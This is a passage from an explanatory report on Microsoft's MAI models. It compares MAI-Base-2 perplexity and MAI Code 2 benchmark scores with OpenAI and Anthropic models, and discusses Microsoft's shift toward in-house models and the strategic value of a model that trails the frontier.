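| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| MAI-Base-2 | 0.819 | 44% |
| OpenAI model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | about 0.76 | 47% |

In November, Suleyman described MAI-Base-2's result as "in the same ballpark" as the base of GPT-5.6 Sol. He had told staff in October that his model was ahead. The November claim is weaker but better supported, because it refers to a score that Microsoft has published. That comparison puts MAI-Base-2 close to a model that OpenAI had since replaced, and behind OpenAI's newest ones.

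Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, welcomes the measure but raises two problems. Scores from different laboratories are hard to compare because their tokenizers and training data differ. Microsoft used OpenAI's o200k_base tokenizer for MAI-Base-1, so the tokenizers may not differ here if it kept that one. The measure also covers only pre-training. OpenAI's score barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while its products improved greatly through reasoning and other post-training.

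For that reason, 0.819 is little help in predicting how good a Microsoft reasoning model built on MAI-Base-2 would be. It doesn't help to place MAI-Thinking-1 either, because Microsoft measured MAI-Base-1 in bits per byte on different texts, and nobody can convert those results to OpenAI's scale without running the test.

### Does anything replace MAI-Thinking-1?

At Ignite, its November conference for business customers, Microsoft released seven more models, including MAI Code 2 and MAI Code 2 Flash for programming, MAI Cyber 2 Flash for security and MAI Image 2.7. *Microsoft launches seven MAI models at Ignite 2026* (gen-ai.news, 2026) also lists MAI Realtime 1, for spoken conversation, and MAI Decision 1.1.

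None of them is a new general reasoning model, and MAI-Thinking-1 was still the "Thinking" entry on Microsoft AI's website after the event. By then, it was the only June model whose line had no new version number. Between June and November, Microsoft updated MAI-Code-1-Flash to version 1.1 and then to MAI Code 2, MAI-Image-2.5 to 2.7, MAI-Transcribe-1.5 to 2, and MAI-Voice-2 to 2.1. These quick updates are good evidence that the hill-climbing machine works for smaller and more specialised models, but Microsoft has yet to show a second round of improvement for the flagship.

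For programming, MAI Code 2 looks like a replacement in practice. Microsoft AI's *MAI Code 2 and Code 2 Flash* (2026) recommends it for debugging, changes across several files and reasoning about whole repositories, which is much of what Microsoft advertised MAI-Thinking-1 for. It costs less per token even at its standard price. Microsoft tested it against two rivals in the command-line version of GitHub Copilot, and Aleinikov gives these scores for Opus 5.5:

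| Test | MAI Code 2 | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE 1.1 | 73.2 | 69.0 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 84.6 | 78.7 |
| FrontierCode 1.1 | 52.0 | 56.0 |
| SWE-Atlas | 43.1 | 57.5 |
| Average | 63.2 | 65.3 |

GPT-6.1 Sol averaged 64.1. At the launch, Microsoft AI summarised the results as 96% of Opus 5.5's performance for 5% of the price. The average is accurate but includes a 14.4-point deficit on SWE-Atlas. The 5% figure depends on a half-price offer that runs until 17 May 2027, after which Aleinikov expects the cost to be about 10% of Opus's. That would still be a large saving on work that MAI Code 2 can do.

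Terminal work was MAI-Thinking-1's weakest area in June and is now MAI Code 2's strongest. This supports Microsoft's explanation that the older model lacked training on such tasks.

Microsoft has not yet tuned its new MAI Code 2 coding models for fundamental science or very long agent tasks, according to TrustList's *MAI Code 2*, a directory entry that summarises Microsoft's announcement. Someone who wants a Microsoft model for mathematics or scientific reasoning still has to use MAI-Thinking-1.

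Less is known about how much of MAI-Thinking-1's recipe the newer models share. MAI-Base-2 also uses a mixture of experts and GB200 chips, but it is sparser, using 2.9% of its parameters per token instead of 3.6%. A reasoning model built on it would need about 2.3 times as much computation per token as MAI-Thinking-1 and 2.9 times as much memory, so it would probably not be in the same weight class by any definition.

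### Which models Microsoft uses itself

Microsoft has started moving tasks in its products from its partners' models to its own. In July, chief executive Satya Nadella announced that MAI models were taking over tasks in GitHub Copilot, Excel and Outlook, and that Copilot Chat and PowerPoint would be next, according to *Microsoft remplace les modèles d'OpenAI et d'Anthropic au sein de GitHub Copilot*. *Microsoft swaps in its own AI over OpenAI in some apps* (Stan, 2026) also describes a shift in some features rather than whole products.

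金融界's *微软启用自研MAI模型，每周处理数万AI任务，推进Copilot重组* (2026), a summary of a Bloomberg report, put the MAI models' traffic in Excel and Outlook at tens of thousands of prompts a week, a small part of Microsoft's total AI use at the time. Even 50,000 a week would be about five a minute. The model that Microsoft is known to have adapted for Excel was the much smaller MAI-Code-1-Flash, not MAI-Thinking-1.

Microsoft has added in-house models while continuing to offer its partners' models. In October, 凤凰网 still described Copilot as using OpenAI's models and Azure as selling them. GitHub Copilot now also offers MAI Code 2 and MAI Code 2 Flash, both generally available according to Aleinikov. Microsoft's tests suggest that its command-line tool can also run GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5.

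### Is it worth having a model behind the frontier?

MAI-Thinking-1 could be strategically valuable to Microsoft even if it doesn't win benchmarks. The Context's *Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) treats matching GPT as less important than Microsoft now having a strong reasoning model that doesn't depend on OpenAI. The Stack sees the release as Microsoft declaring that it won't replace its dependence on OpenAI with dependence on Anthropic. Constellation Research says Microsoft is "playing catch-up" in models but thinks it has the right approach.

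Microsoft trained MAI-Thinking-1 on Nvidia's chips, split its text with OpenAI's tokenizer and chose web pages with the help of an Alibaba model, so The Context exaggerates when it describes the model as trained entirely on Microsoft's own stack. Microsoft does control the weights, the training process and the choice of chips to run the model on, which is enough to keep a product going if a partner raises its prices or withdraws a model.

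The cost argument has the most support, but mainly from other MAI models. *At Ignite, Microsoft Makes the Case for “Good Enough” Coding Models* (Smith, 2026) describes a bet that software teams need affordable models for particular tasks more than they need the best model for every job. Software can then send each request to the cheapest model that can handle it. According to 金融界, Suleyman said in June that Microsoft was trying to spend less on Anthropic's models by using more of its own. A small coding model serves that purpose well by handling routine edits, but a large general model has to be good enough to take over harder requests, which is where MAI-Thinking-1 trails its rivals most.

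The model's effect on Microsoft's bargaining power is harder to assess. An alternative can help Microsoft negotiate even if Microsoft rarely uses it, as long as its partners believe it could switch. A switch was believable in June for everyday assistance, where raters found little difference between MAI-Thinking-1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but not for the most difficult agent work. Microsoft also has less to gain than an ordinary customer from pressing OpenAI, because it owns a stake in OpenAI that would lose value with every customer OpenAI lost to MAI models.

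Tech Times' *Microsoft Built Its Own AI To Depend On OpenAI And Anthropic Less* (2026) called the model a milestone in reducing Microsoft's dependence, but said its results needed neutral replication. Aleinikov argues that even MAI Code 2 cannot simply replace Opus 5.5 on complex repositories. The AI Economy called Microsoft's reliance on OpenAI a "structural dependency", and the July figures suggest that one model release did little to change it.

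Suleyman gave the strongest reason to doubt that a mid-sized model is enough. In the keynote that introduced MAI-Thinking-1, he said that "intelligence is now a function of compute" and predicted that developers would use a thousand times more compute for frontier models within a few years. If he is right, a model trained on about 7 × 10²⁴ operations will fall further behind, and its value to Microsoft lies in what the team learned by building it. MAI-Base-2 is the first sign that Microsoft is willing to pay for more compute.
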